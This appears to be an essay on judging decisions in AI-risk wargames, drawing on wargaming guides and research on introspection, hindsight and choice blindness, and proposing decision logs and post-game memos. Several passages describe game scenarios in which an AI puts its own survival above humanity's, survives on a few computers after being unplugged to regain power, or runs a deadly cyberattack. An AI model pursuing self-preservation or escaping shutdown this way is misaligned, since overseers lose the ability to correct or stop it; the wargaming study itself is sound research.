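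Downes-Martin recommends studying how players interpret information instead of treating their choices as predictions. Organisers should record which options players rejected and why, then change the information and see whether the decisions change. In Two Moonshots, for instance, RAND could tell some groups that independent experts had confirmed the company's claim and others that the experts doubted it. If both groups gave the same advice, the claim probably mattered less than the players thought.

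Players find it harder still to predict what other people will do. They often mirror-image, assuming that an opponent thinks as they do. Few people can think like decision makers from another culture, and Downes-Martin points out that even expatriates from that culture may have political agendas or know little about how their government works. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes human role-play of adversaries as limited by analysts' availability and biases, and reports on a wargame that tried using AI in that role.

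Most of the in-person Intelligence Rising games took place in the US, Britain and other parts of Europe, and none took place in China. The facilitators noticed that many players were more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones, and doubted that confident portrayals were accurate. Even Americans had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that over the years they became more accepting of the idea of China winning the race. They also report that "China" was at least as diligent about AI safety as the US in the games, but this is mainly evidence about how mostly Western players imagine China.

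Playing an advanced AI raises the same difficulty in an extreme form. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in an AI Futures Project game and admits that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans. A superintelligence may also have goals that no human player would think of.

Downes-Martin's remedy for mirror-imaging is to make the opponent as dangerous as its capabilities allow and ignore its culture. This works when players know those capabilities, as they might with a missile force, but a superintelligence's capabilities are themselves in dispute. A more useful remedy here is to record what each side intended and what the other side thought it intended, then compare the two. If the AI player holds back some work to avoid a public panic and the government player takes this for sabotage, the record shows the misunderstanding,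 even though nobody knows how a real AI would behave.

Finally, players pursue goals of their own, so a move that looks foolish for the character may still suit the player. Players may want to win, please a boss, or prove that a favourite idea works. In almost every Intelligence Rising game, at least one player championed AI safety, and the facilitators suggest that this could reflect personal beliefs or a cynical attempt to gain influence in the game. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk. A player from an AI company might want to show that companies behave responsibly.

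To deal with this, Downes-Martin recommends publishing victory conditions that fit the purpose of the game, giving the opposing side a real chance to win, and rewarding players for revealing the risks and drawbacks of their own decisions. A team that wanted to deploy its AI would then earn credit for explaining how deployment could go wrong. Downes-Martin also argues that a wargame can provide evidence against a plan but never for it, because a game follows only one of an enormous number of possible paths. That is too strict. A plan that survives many serious attempts to defeat it gains some support, though how much depends on the quality of the rulings in those games.

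### The adjudicator's beliefs become the game's facts

In a board game, everyone knows a team's odds of winning a dice roll, but in an AI game somebody has to decide what the odds are. Intelligence Rising ends with a roll to determine whether the most advanced AI is safe, and the facilitators settled this in different ways. In Adler's game, dice determined the AI's values at the outset, and the result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good when the two conflicted.

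Suppose the facilitator of the halt scenario rolls a twenty-sided die to decide whether the system is dangerous. An optimistic facilitator makes it dangerous only on a 1, while a pessimistic one makes it dangerous on any number from 1 to 16. A player who thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous will halt in both games. The table shows how that player would fare on average.

| Facilitator's chance of danger | Cost of halting | Expected cost of not halting | Average Brier score for "20%" |
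|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 10 | 80 | 0.52 |

The same decision is a mistake when an optimistic facilitator runs the game and clearly correct when a pessimistic one does. The same forecast also scores far worse in the pessimist's game. Running either game a thousand times would only measure that facilitator's opinion more precisely.

Sometimes a game's ending depends on opinion rather than dice. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in which the players responded to a rogue AI by unplugging all the servers. They still lost, because copies of the AI had survived on a few computers, and the players largely agreed afterwards that a superintelligence would find some way to regain power. Someone who thought the AI couldn't recover from a few computers could have made the same moves and called them a success. Facilitators also have little time to weigh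 these arguments during play. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* who had played in an AI Futures game of over six hours felt that quick, improvised rulings had limited the game.

Designers also turn a belief about the pace of AI progress into a fact of the game. In Adler's game, AI advanced at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*, so a government player who planned for ten more years of gradual progress was bound to look unprepared. *AI 2027* was itself based partly on wargames, according to the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. A later game that unfolds much like the scenario is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate.

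Intelligence Rising's designers deliberately made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, to show players that it might be faster than they expected. A player who shared the designers' best guess would therefore have planned for slower progress and done badly. The sped-up timeline later matched reality surprisingly well, but that doesn't mean a player who in 2020 expected slower progress had reasoned poorly from what was known then.

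### What a reviewer can still judge

The organisers can reasonably answer much of this by saying that their games are not forecasts. Girven describes the purpose of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". On this view, a game succeeds if it reveals which assumptions the players' decisions depend on, whether or not those assumptions are true. Two Moonshots did this by showing how much the players' decisions depended on the value of being first. RAND also plans to rerun Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players a way to identify an attacker quickly, to see whether they help.

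The reply works only if the organisers don't also treat the results as forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments explore nationalising AI companies early, in case regulation is not enough. They base this partly on outside evidence, and the games add support only if the players and rulings resemble the real world. Intelligence Rising also aims to make people more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. An organiser with that aim has a reason to choose frightening endings, so it is even more important not to judge players by those endings.

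A reviewer can still check a decision against the player's own beliefs. An adviser who puts p at 10% and recommends speeding up has made an error by their own numbers, whatever the true value of p, unless they had another reason that they left out.

One can also judge a decision by how well it holds up across several beliefs. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. The players thought an attack by China would be an act of war and might require moves to deter China near Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help quickly. They considered these responses incompatible, but they found others that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

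On the second turn, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, and the facilitator asks them to reassess their earlier advice. This invites hindsight bias. A player who favored confronting China now looks rash, although AI agents were scripted as the attackers in all four runs, regardless of the first-turn evidence. It is fairer to judge the player by whether they considered other attackers, tried to find out more, and avoided steps that would be hard to reverse if China was innocent.

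Some mistakes are visible without any theory of superintelligence. For example, relying on communications that an opponent may control is a flaw in a plan, whether the opponent is an AI or a foreign army. After learning about the rogue AI, players in all four runs recommended responses that required coordination with companies and other countries. Smith and colleagues report that players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need to coordinate.

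Players can also forecast one another's choices, and these forecasts depend much less on the adjudicator's views on AI. Before a treaty takes effect, each team could write down the chance that each of the others will comply. The teams' secret answers about their own compliance would settle these forecasts, and a reviewer could check their calibration over many games. The scores would show how well players understood one another, but not how well they understood governments or AI.

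## Can players say afterwards why they chose as they did?

A reviewer who suspects that a team anchored on a figure in its briefing would probably learn little by asking the players whether it influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which sixty students guessed the average behaviour of other students in three psychology studies. Some of them first learned how one randomly chosen participant had behaved. This information strongly affected their estimates in some conditions and had no effect in others, but they reported relying on it to the same moderate degree in all conditions.

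A memo written from memory is full of such answers, and players can get them wrong while being completely sincere.

### Explanations that sound right

In another of these studies, which looked like a consumer survey, 52 passers-by picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied it had mattered, although Nisbett and Wilson admit that some may have wanted to avoid looking silly.

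Nisbett and Wilson also had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and then name, among other things, a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the related answer (Tide, in this example) from 10% to 20%. The students explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mothers used Tide. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all the students could still recall them. Some of these explanations may be true. If 10% would have given the related answer anyway, the word pairs made no difference for about half of those who gave it. But nobody could tell from a student's explanation whether the pairs had affected that student's answer.

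Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a decision by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would, rather than by searching their memory for the cause. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows gave students a job applicant's file and varied five details, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The students rated the applicant and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgment.

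For ratings of intelligence, the students' reports closely matched the true effects (a correlation of 0.94), but so did the outsiders' guesses (0.98). For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the students' reports had almost no relation to the true effects (correlations between −0.31 and 0.14). The students and the outsiders largely agreed with each other on all four ratings.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because each correlation compares only five averages, one per detail. A figure of 0.14 is therefore compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the students did have some insight into their own judgements. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a broader critique, calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argues that people in their experiments may have responded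 to cues about what the experimenters expected.

People also explain their choices more accurately when they have learned explicit rules. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can partly report how they weigh evidence, and Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to training in what evidence should count. A safety lead who halts a deployment on the rule "if a safety test fails, stop" may likewise report the true cause of the decision.

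A reviewer can adapt the comparison with outsiders by asking people who did not play to read the scenario and guess the team's reasons. If their guesses match the memos, the players' explanations may still be right, but they add little to what a stranger could have guessed.

### Defending a choice one never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in 13% of the 354 swapped trials. Including what they said in interviews afterwards, the figure was no more than 26%.

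Most people therefore gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

A later experiment is closer to a memo because participants answered serious questions in writing. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 moral or political statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of e-mail now appeared to want to permit it. Participants read their answers aloud and explained them. At least one reversal was accepted by 69% of them, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite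 of their original view at least once. Strong opinions helped only partly, since people missed 31% of the reversals even when they had marked the extreme end of the scale.

How often people notice that their answers have been altered varies a lot with the experiment's design. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the altered answers in one experiment and 41% in another. In the first experiment of *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 56 people in Argentina caught 40% of the alterations, and those who noticed a discrepancy assumed that they had made a mistake.

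Some people may also notice a swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested 64 people across two computer versions of the task and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise, though some of the eye data were unusable. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not participants mentioned them, and some participants later identified swaps they had not reported at the time. The paper concludes that people often notice but hesitate to speak. But a wider pupil doesn't prove that someone consciously knew what had happened, and in the first experiment only 11 people had data for swaps they never reported at all.

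Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found further evidence of deference in the three experiments reported in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. People were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed less reliable. But generally more compliant people have not been found to be more prone to choice blindness, so deference may not fully explain the effect.

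Suppose the control team sends out a form that begins "You halted because the safety test failed. Please explain your thinking." A player who halted out of worry about public anger may accept the summary without noticing the error, or notice it and assume that the staff know best. Either way, the memo gives the wrong reason for the halt. The form should quote the team's own words from the time and ask players to correct anything that looks wrong.

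### Remembering the earlier estimate

Players may also remember their estimates as closer to the result than they were, as the people who made forecasts about President Nixon's trips did. These errors make players look more skilful than they were.

Take the earlier example of the player who put the danger at 20% for each of five systems and got a Brier score of 0.16. Suppose that, weeks later, the player remembers saying 35% for the dangerous system and 10% for each of the others. The remembered forecasts score much better:

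(4 × 0.10² + 0.65²) / 5 ≈ 0.09

A reviewer who trusted the player's memory would conclude that the player could tell dangerous systems from safe ones, even though the player had rated them all the same.

Discussion can distort memory too, even when nobody has learned a result. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment in which Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children to other schools for racial integration. One to two weeks later, students who agreed about busing discussed it in groups of three. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued persistently for the other side.

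Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered accurately. The participants who had supported busing remembered, on average, having opposed it, and more strongly than the original opponents did. None of the students said that the discussion had changed their minds.

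These were opinions, not forecasts, and a skilled persuader had set out to change them. Still, a hotwash can put players in much the same position. If a respected officer argues that the danger was obvious, a player who had put its probability at 20% may leave believing they had thought it obvious all along.

### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that Nisbett and Wilson's examples mostly come from asking the wrong questions at the wrong time. In their account, people briefly hold whatever they are attending to in short-term memory and can put it into words with little effort. A report made during a task (a concurrent report) can draw on that memory directly. A report made afterwards (a retrospective report) depends on what the person can still retrieve, and people tend to fill the gaps by inference.

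The two papers interpret a classic experiment differently. In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it as a pendulum, but fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some who had also seen a useless hint credited that one instead. Ericsson and Simon point out that people who remembered reaching the solution in a single step did not recall the hint, while everyone who remembered more than one step mentioned it. They think the first group had no intermediate step left in memory to report.

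They also cite experiments in which people said how they would sort cards before sorting them. In one, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This shows that people can state a simple rule they are about to follow, but a crisis cabinet's decision is rarely that simple.

Reports made at the time also have gaps. People under heavy mental load tend to stop talking, and practice makes some steps so automatic that people have nothing to report about them. An experienced officer may therefore have less to say about a quick decision than a novice, and a blank in the log at the height of a crisis doesn't mean nobody was thinking. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's rule that a record is fairly reliable only for what it contains.

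The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning. The table applies these points of agreement to questions a memo might ask.

| Question | Can the player answer it? |
|---|---|
| "How likely did you think it was that the system was dangerous?" | Yes, if they answer before learning the result |
| "Which options did the team discuss?" | Yes, soon afterwards, though they may forget some |
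| "What were you planning to do next?" | Yes, at the time |
| "What caused you to halt?" | Often only with a plausible theory, unless they were following an explicit rule |
| "Did the 5% in the briefing influence you?" | Not reliably |
| "What would you have done if the test had passed?" | Only with a prediction, since there is nothing to remember |
| "Why did you take more risk than the other teams?" | Not from memory, since they made no such comparison during play |

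For the last four questions, comparing matched teams is a better method than asking.

A reviewer can still use the reasons players give, as long as the reviewer treats them as arguments and doesn't assume they caused the decision. If a team wrote in its log during play that halting would mean a loss of 10 and deploying could mean a loss of 100, anyone can check whether that argument was sound. But the players may have halted for a different reason, such as the most senior person looking worried.

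### What players are willing to write

Players may also know what they thought but leave it out of their account. Much of what wargamers know about this comes from experience, not from measurements of how rank or grading changes what people admit. The Australian Defence Force's *Feedback from Participants*, background reading for wargaming courses in 2020, lists several risks. Interviewers may hesitate to ask a general about a blunder, and players may give the answer they think the interviewer wants. Some players avoid a topic because a recording could be used against them later, and some suspect that observers with clipboards are there to grade them.

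According to the same guidance, participants in a good after-action review will usually admit where they went wrong, but often nobody explains why they acted as they did. Once a bad result has made the mistake look obvious, players see no point in going over their reasoning, even though it may have been sound. Repeated questions in front of the group become tiresome, so the guidance suggests one-on-one interviews.

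Sponsors and career concerns also put pressure on players. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports the conclusions of a working group of 17 experienced wargamers. The group used three risk factors from research on scientific fraud: people think they already know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce the work exactly. It found all three in wargaming, but stressed that they don't prove dishonesty. It recommended an independent peer review board and wanted sponsors kept away from adjudication and from playing Blue. A player whose sponsor favours a plan has a reason to write that it failed through bad luck.

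Grades can distort a memo. Students may hide their doubts if they expect marks for success, or confess to harmless mistakes if they expect marks for admitting error. Removing names offers limited protection, because in a team of five a player's role often identifies them. It also prevents the reviewer from matching a memo to that player's log. A code number that only an outside analyst can trace would allow the match without showing the player's name to the instructor or sponsor.

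Players can't report pressure they didn't notice, even when promised confidentiality. Nisbett and Wilson recount experiments by Latané and Darley in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. The participants denied that the others had influenced them, no matter how the researchers asked. A junior player may be just as sincere in denying that a general's opinion influenced their choice.

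### What a useful memo requires

Before the adjudicator announces the result, players need to record their estimates, their options and the arguments they have raised. The record should be short, because demanding a full explanation can change the decision. Ericsson and Simon describe a study in which clinical psychologists had to explain their judgements as they made them. The psychologists took two to three times as long and seemed to weigh the evidence differently. Players should therefore record what they are already discussing, without having to justify their decision.

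Players should record their beliefs and options in the memo before they explain what caused their decisions, because writing a justification may change what they remember believing. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson summarise, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the view they had defended, then reported that they had held it a week earlier. Similarly, a player who begins the memo by defending the halt could remember being surer of the danger than they were.

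Players should also write alone before the hotwash, so that other players' accounts don't influence what they remember. This preserves disagreements that a forceful speaker might otherwise suppress. It doesn't guarantee candour, since Ericsson and Simon cite a creativity test that linked written answers to more self-censorship than spoken ones. Downes-Martin and colleagues worked this way at their own meeting, silently sorting written ideas into groups before debating them. They also wrote individual papers days or weeks later, which captured their considered views but could not show what each had thought before the debate. Players who change their minds during a hotwash should add a separate, dated entry and leave the first one unchanged.

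## What should a post-game memo contain, and how does it expose each error?

A memo exposes errors only if a reviewer can compare it with something written earlier. The reviewer needs the log a team keeps during play, the memos its players write afterwards, and the adjudicator's record of the rulings. If a player writes in the memo that they put the danger at 15% and the log has 25%, anyone can see the mismatch, even if the player was unaware of it.

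Wargamers already do parts of this, mostly to answer a sponsor's questions. The other parts combine ideas from psychological research, and nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence in a wargame.

| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide before the game what to record | Wargaming practice |
| 2. Log each decision and its reasons before the result | Wargaming and emergency-service practice |
| 3. Add rejected options, probabilities and what would change the team's mind | Advice to wargamers (rejected options), decision journals (probabilities), synthesis (the rest) |
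| 4. Record what each team was told and the odds behind each ruling | Wargaming practice (what teams were told), synthesis (the odds) |
| 5. Write alone before anyone reveals the hidden facts | Wargaming practice (individual written answers), synthesis (the timing) |
| 6. Write again after the reveal | Synthesis |
| 7. Compare the log, the memos and the adjudicator's record | Advice to wargamers (comparing the two sides' intentions), synthesis (the rest) |

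### What to write during play

Analysts often notice something interesting after a game and want to know why it happened. *Data Collection for Analysis* (Appleget and Cameron, 2019) recommends putting considerable effort into planning the data collection so that such questions are easy to answer. It also recommends keeping the plan adaptable, because players' decisions can lead to events the analysts did not expect.

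Many teams already write something close to a decision log. In *War Gamers' Handbook*, a guide for staff at the US Naval War College, Burns describes a move sheet on which each team records its actions, its reasons and the outcomes it intends. British emergency services have a similar form, JESIP's *Joint Decision Log* (2016), for incidents that several services handle together. Commanders use it to record what they know, what could go wrong, what options they have, why they chose one, and what they think will happen.

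"What we think will happen" is hard to score without a number. Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping a Decision Journal*, a template for everyday decisions, asks people to list the alternatives and give their confidence as a percentage. A log for a wargame could combine these forms in five short entries:

- the options the team considered
- the option it chose, and the main reason for rejecting each of the others
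- two to four key beliefs, each with a probability and a turn by which the adjudicator can settle it
- what evidence would change the team's mind
- each player's private estimate for the most important belief, written before the discussion

The private estimates matter because a reviewer can't check a player's memory against a team figure that the player never agreed with.

JESIP's good-practice guide, *Joint Decision Logging*, tells commanders to make entries at the first reasonable opportunity and to explain any delay of more than a few minutes. A wargame can have a stricter rule, because the adjudicator controls when players learn the result. If the log is part of the move sheet, the adjudicator can refuse to rule on a move until the entry is complete.

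The adjudicator also has to record what information each player received, so that a reviewer can judge each decision by what the team knew. *The Data Collection and Management Plan*, a guide to wargame design, asks organisers whether they have such a record. Before rolling any dice, the adjudicator should also write down the odds of each uncertain event and note which moves raised or lowered them. An entry might read, "Accident: 1 to 6 on a twenty-sided die. A faster shutdown would have made it 1 to 5. A second safety test on turn two would have made it 1." This adds work for a busy adjudicator, but without these notes nobody can check whether players blame the right move.

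The usual ways of evaluating an AI game don't establish whether a particular decision was sound. For Intelligence Rising, CSER lists three methods: surveys before and after the game, observation during play, and the facilitator's assessment. Comparing the surveys can show that players' views changed, but not whether they decided well.

### What to write afterwards

Players write the first part of the memo alone, after their last move and before the hotwash. At this point nobody has told them what the other teams were secretly doing or whether the system was really dangerous. The Naval War College already has players type individual answers to analysts' questions, but during a discussion that brings all the teams together.

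In the first part, the player names the decision that mattered most, gives the reasons for it, and rates its quality from 0 to 10. The player should also name the move that did most to bring about the present situation. Wintjes suggests also asking officers when they thought they needed to change their plan, what made them think so, and whether the people carrying out their orders understood what the officers wanted.

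The form can quote the move the team submitted, but it should leave out the probabilities, because someone who has just read "25%" can't show whether they would have remembered it. The analysts should also withhold their own impressions until players have finished writing. Naval Postgraduate School's *Analyze and Report Phase* (2020), notes for a wargaming course, mentions a similar precaution, withholding early findings from players during the game to avoid biasing their decisions.

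The organisers then reveal the hidden facts, and each player writes the second part. In it, the player rates the decision again and states the probabilities they remember logging. Players see the log and the adjudicator's record only after finishing this part. They add corrections at the end and leave what they wrote earlier unchanged.

### The sign of each error

The numbers in the last column are rough. For overconfidence, hindsight bias and outcome bias, that much data would reveal an error of plausible size about 80% of the time or more, with a false alarm rate of about 5%.

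| Error | What to compare | Sign of the error | How many are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Logged probabilities and how often the events happened | Things the player called 90% likely happen much less often | 20 forecasts for a large gap, about 75 for a small one |
| Hindsight bias | Remembered and logged probabilities | Memories have moved towards the result | About 15 forecasts, or nearly 60 with a check for ordinary forgetting |
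| Outcome bias | Ratings by readers who know the result and readers who don't | The two groups rate the same decision differently | About 50 readers in each group |
| Misplaced blame | The move a player blames and the adjudicator's record | The blamed move hardly changed the odds | One game for a single mistake, about 80 players for a tendency |
| Mirror-imaging | One side's reading of a move and the other side's logged intention | The wrong reading matches what the reader would have done | About six misreadings |

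Anchoring is missing because it takes matched teams with different briefings to reveal it.

The number of forecasts a reviewer needs to detect overconfidence depends on how overconfident the player is. Twenty are enough if the player's 90% forecasts come true only 57% of the time, like those of the officials Friedman studied. A reviewer who treats 15 or fewer correct forecasts out of 20 as a warning would catch this player 97% of the time and wrongly flag a well-calibrated player about 4% of the time. A player whose 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time is much harder to catch, so the reviewer needs about 75 forecasts.

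Few players will say "90%" twenty times in a game, but a reviewer can combine forecasts made at different confidence levels by adding up the probabilities. Someone who makes ten forecasts at 90% and ten at 70% expects 9 + 7 = 16 of them to come true. Forecasts that share an assumption still provide less evidence than independent ones.

To reveal hindsight bias, a memo must record what probability the player remembers writing down, not how likely the event now seems. *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the research, describes a voter who in August 2008 gives Barack Obama about a 60% chance of becoming president, and after the election concludes that the chance had been at least 80%. The voter may have learned something from the size of the victory that justifies the higher figure, but would be misremembering if he claimed to have given Obama 80% in August.

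Suppose a player's memory of each forecast is typically off by 15 points at random, and knowing the result shifts it another 10 points towards what happened. About 15 forecasts would be enough to detect that shift, provided that ordinary forgetting doesn't also shift memories in a consistent direction. To check this, the organisers can randomly divide the forecasts that are still unsettled when play ends, then ask players to recall half before the results are revealed and half after. Forgetting affects both halves, but knowing the results can affect only the second. This check needs nearly 30 forecasts in each half, so an analyst would have to combine recalled forecasts from a whole team.

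Outcome bias takes the most readers to detect. Every reader gets the same log entry, but only half of them learn how the game ended. Aiyer and colleagues found a gap of 1.10 standard deviations between ratings of a physician's decision after a success and after a failure. If ratings from readers who don't know the result fall halfway between, the gap to detect is 0.55 standard deviations, which takes about 50 readers in each group. Telling one group that the game ended well and the other that it ended badly would take only about 14 in each, but the organisers would be telling some readers something false and would have to correct it afterwards.

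A college that runs the same game every year could find 100 readers. For a single game, it is more practical to ask one or two people who don't know the result to rate the decision from the log. The result can't influence their ratings, although one or two raters aren't enough to measure anyone's bias. It is also worth comparing the player's ratings from before and after the reveal. If the rating falls, the player should be able to name something the team could have known or done at the time. A fall with no such reason is a sign of outcome bias. However, the player may remember the first rating and repeat it, which would hide the effect.

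The adjudicator's note about the accident can expose misplaced blame. A faster shutdown would have cut the chance of an accident from 30% to 25%, while a second test on turn two would have cut it to 5%. A player who blames the slow shutdown has picked a move that hardly mattered in this game, though it might matter in a real accident. Identifying tendencies across players takes more data. If 60% of losing players blame luck and 30% of winning players credit it, an analyst would need about 40 of each to detect the difference reliably.

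Mirror-imaging is only one of many reasons players misread an opponent. To help identify it, Blue's log needs two entries about each important Red move: what Blue thinks Red intends, and what Blue would intend in Red's place. The comparison should include only moves where Blue misreads Red's intention and would have had a different intention from Red's. If each move has four plausible intentions, a random wrong guess would match Blue's own intention one time in three. If five out of six misreadings match it, chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce that many matches only about 2% of the time.

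Downes-Martin adds that this comparison usually works in only one direction. If American officers play Blue, we can learn something about how they think from the way they misread Red. But if other Americans play Red, their misreadings of Blue show little about the country they represent.

### A memo for the halt example

In the halt example, the team's log entry, written before the adjudicator ruled on the move, might look like this:

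- Options: halt, deploy to everyone, or deploy to 1,000 users.
- Choice: halt. Full deployment has an expected loss of 20, against 10 for halting. We might not be able to contain a dangerous system even with 1,000 users.
- Beliefs: 20% that the system is dangerous. 60% that a rival deploys something similar within two turns.
- Private estimates of the danger: 5%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 35%.
- What would change our minds: anything that brings the danger below 10%.

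The system turns out to be safe. The next table gives two versions of a memo by the player who privately estimated 25%.

| Question | Weak memo | Better memo |
|---|---|---|
| *Before the reveal* | | |
| What did you decide, and why? | "We halted because the test failed." | "We halted because going ahead had twice the expected loss. I was also worried about the press, but I never said so." |
| What else did you consider? | "We could have deployed it." | "Deploying to everyone or to 1,000 users. We doubted that we could contain a dangerous system even in a small release." |
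| What would have changed your mind? | "Better information." | "Anything that put the danger below 10%." |
| How good was the decision, from 0 to 10? | "9. Safety comes first." | "7. The sums were right, but our 20% was just the average of five guesses." |
| *After the reveal* | | |
| What chance of danger did you write down? | "I always thought it was probably fine." | "I think I wrote 15%." |
| How good was the decision? | "3. We paid 10 for nothing." | "Still 7. I'm tempted to say 5, but so far I've learned nothing we could have known at the time." |
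| *After reading the log and the adjudicator's record* | | |
| What do you need to correct? | "Nothing." | "I wrote 25%, not 15%. We could have had a second test for 1 unit, and none of us asked. I now rate the decision 4." |
| What will you do differently? | "Trust the engineers more." | "Ask what another test would cost before choosing between two expensive options." |

The weak memo's rating drops from 9 to 3 only because of the result. The better memo's rating drops from 7 to 4 because the player missed an option. The second test would have reduced the expected cost from 10 to 3, so the player should lower the rating by the same three points if the system proves dangerous.

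Readers can't tell whether "I always thought it was probably fine" shows hindsight bias, because a player who put the danger at 25% did think the system was probably fine. The better memo shows a clear error, since the player remembers an estimate 10 points closer to the result than the one they made, but a single error of that size could easily be chance.

The two lessons would lead to different decisions next time. A team that trusts the engineers more may deploy the next system despite a 20% chance that it is dangerous, accepting an expected loss of 20. A team that asks about another test may find an option with a lower expected loss, whether or not the system is safe. The remark about the press is harder to use because no other document can confirm it. It may be true, or it may only be the player's theory about their own motives.

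### Why one score misleads

The optimistic teammate who privately wrote 5% may feel vindicated. On this one forecast, the Brier score for 5% is 0.05² = 0.0025, while the score for the team's 20% is 0.2² = 0.04, which is 16 times worse. Printing these scores on the memo form would encourage everyone to believe that teammate.

Suppose 20% was the correct estimate. Over many such systems, forecasting 20% would score 0.16 on average, while forecasting 5% would score about 0.18 (0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025).

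The better forecaster has the better average score in the long run but scores worse than the optimist on four systems out of five. The optimist gains 0.0375 on the better forecaster with each safe system and loses 0.2625 with each dangerous one, and so stays ahead until more than one system in eight has proved dangerous. The optimist would still have the better total about one time in five after 20 systems, and about one time in ten after 50. An organiser should hold back the scores until there are enough forecasts to separate skill from luck, and until then give players only the comparison between what they logged and what they remember.

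### How a memo differs from other reviews

| Format | When | What it does well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem | Before the result | Finds risks the plan ignores | How people react to the result |
| Post-game memo | After play, before and after the reveal | Preserves each player's reasoning | Facts the writer never learned |
| Hotwash | Immediately after play | Puts together what different teams knew | Views that players don't voice |
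| Sponsor's report | Weeks or months later | Answers the sponsor's question | One player's reasoning |

In a pre-mortem, a technique popularised by Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why. Nobody knows the result yet, so hindsight can't influence the list. A team could do this in a few minutes before an important move and attach the list to its log. If the plan later fails and a player insists that the cause was obvious, a reviewer can check whether anyone had listed it. If nobody had, the team didn't think of it in the time available, though the failure may still have been foreseeable.

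Players can learn things from the hotwash that no single memo contains. In Wintjes's three-day game, people found out only in the discussion how little the winning corps staff had understood about the heights. Wintjes recommends discussing the plans first, regardless of whether they worked, then the communications, and then how each team reached its decisions. Players give their own impressions before the facilitators ask anything specific. If the players have already written their first memos, a facilitator can start from points where the memos disagree.

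The sponsor's report has a different purpose. The Naval War College aims to deliver it within two months, often with a briefing of 10 to 20 slides for senior officials. The Naval Postgraduate School suggests an initial report within 30 days and allows up to six months for the final report on a large game. Burns describes how analysts sort the notes into categories, often reducing dozens to four to seven themes, and advises them to write for the sponsor's needs. This approach suits a sponsor who wants to know about a plan, but a theme such as "teams were cautious about deployment" could summarise both versions of the halt memo.

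Memos can still improve the report. The Naval Postgraduate School's notes tell analysts to keep feedback that contradicts their findings, even if it is only a player's unsupported opinion, and to weigh it against the other evidence. A memo records such an objection in the player's own words, before the player has heard the analysts' conclusions.

### What players of AI games have published

Some players of AI games have published accounts of their play, which are the closest thing to post-game memos that outsiders can read. These accounts contain a lot of reasoning but very few numbers.

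The facilitator and three players of an online Intelligence Rising game each wrote a post-game memo. In the game, the US and China had agreed to stop most research on more capable AI. When China came close to winning through its strength in cyber operations, the US team let Alphabet, Google's parent company, secretly break the agreement to develop cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and openly pursued AGI. China attacked the company's headquarters and came to dominate the world.

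The China player explained an early change of plan particularly well. China started with five cyber points to America's four, and a three-point lead over everyone for one round would win the game, so the player switched from building up China's AI to building up its cyber power. Anyone with the rules can check this reasoning. The player also reported expecting that the others would probably be kind people who wanted AI to turn out safely, which would make them easy to outmanoeuvre. But the player wrote this after the plan had worked, and a log entry from the first turn would be much better evidence that it was a prediction.

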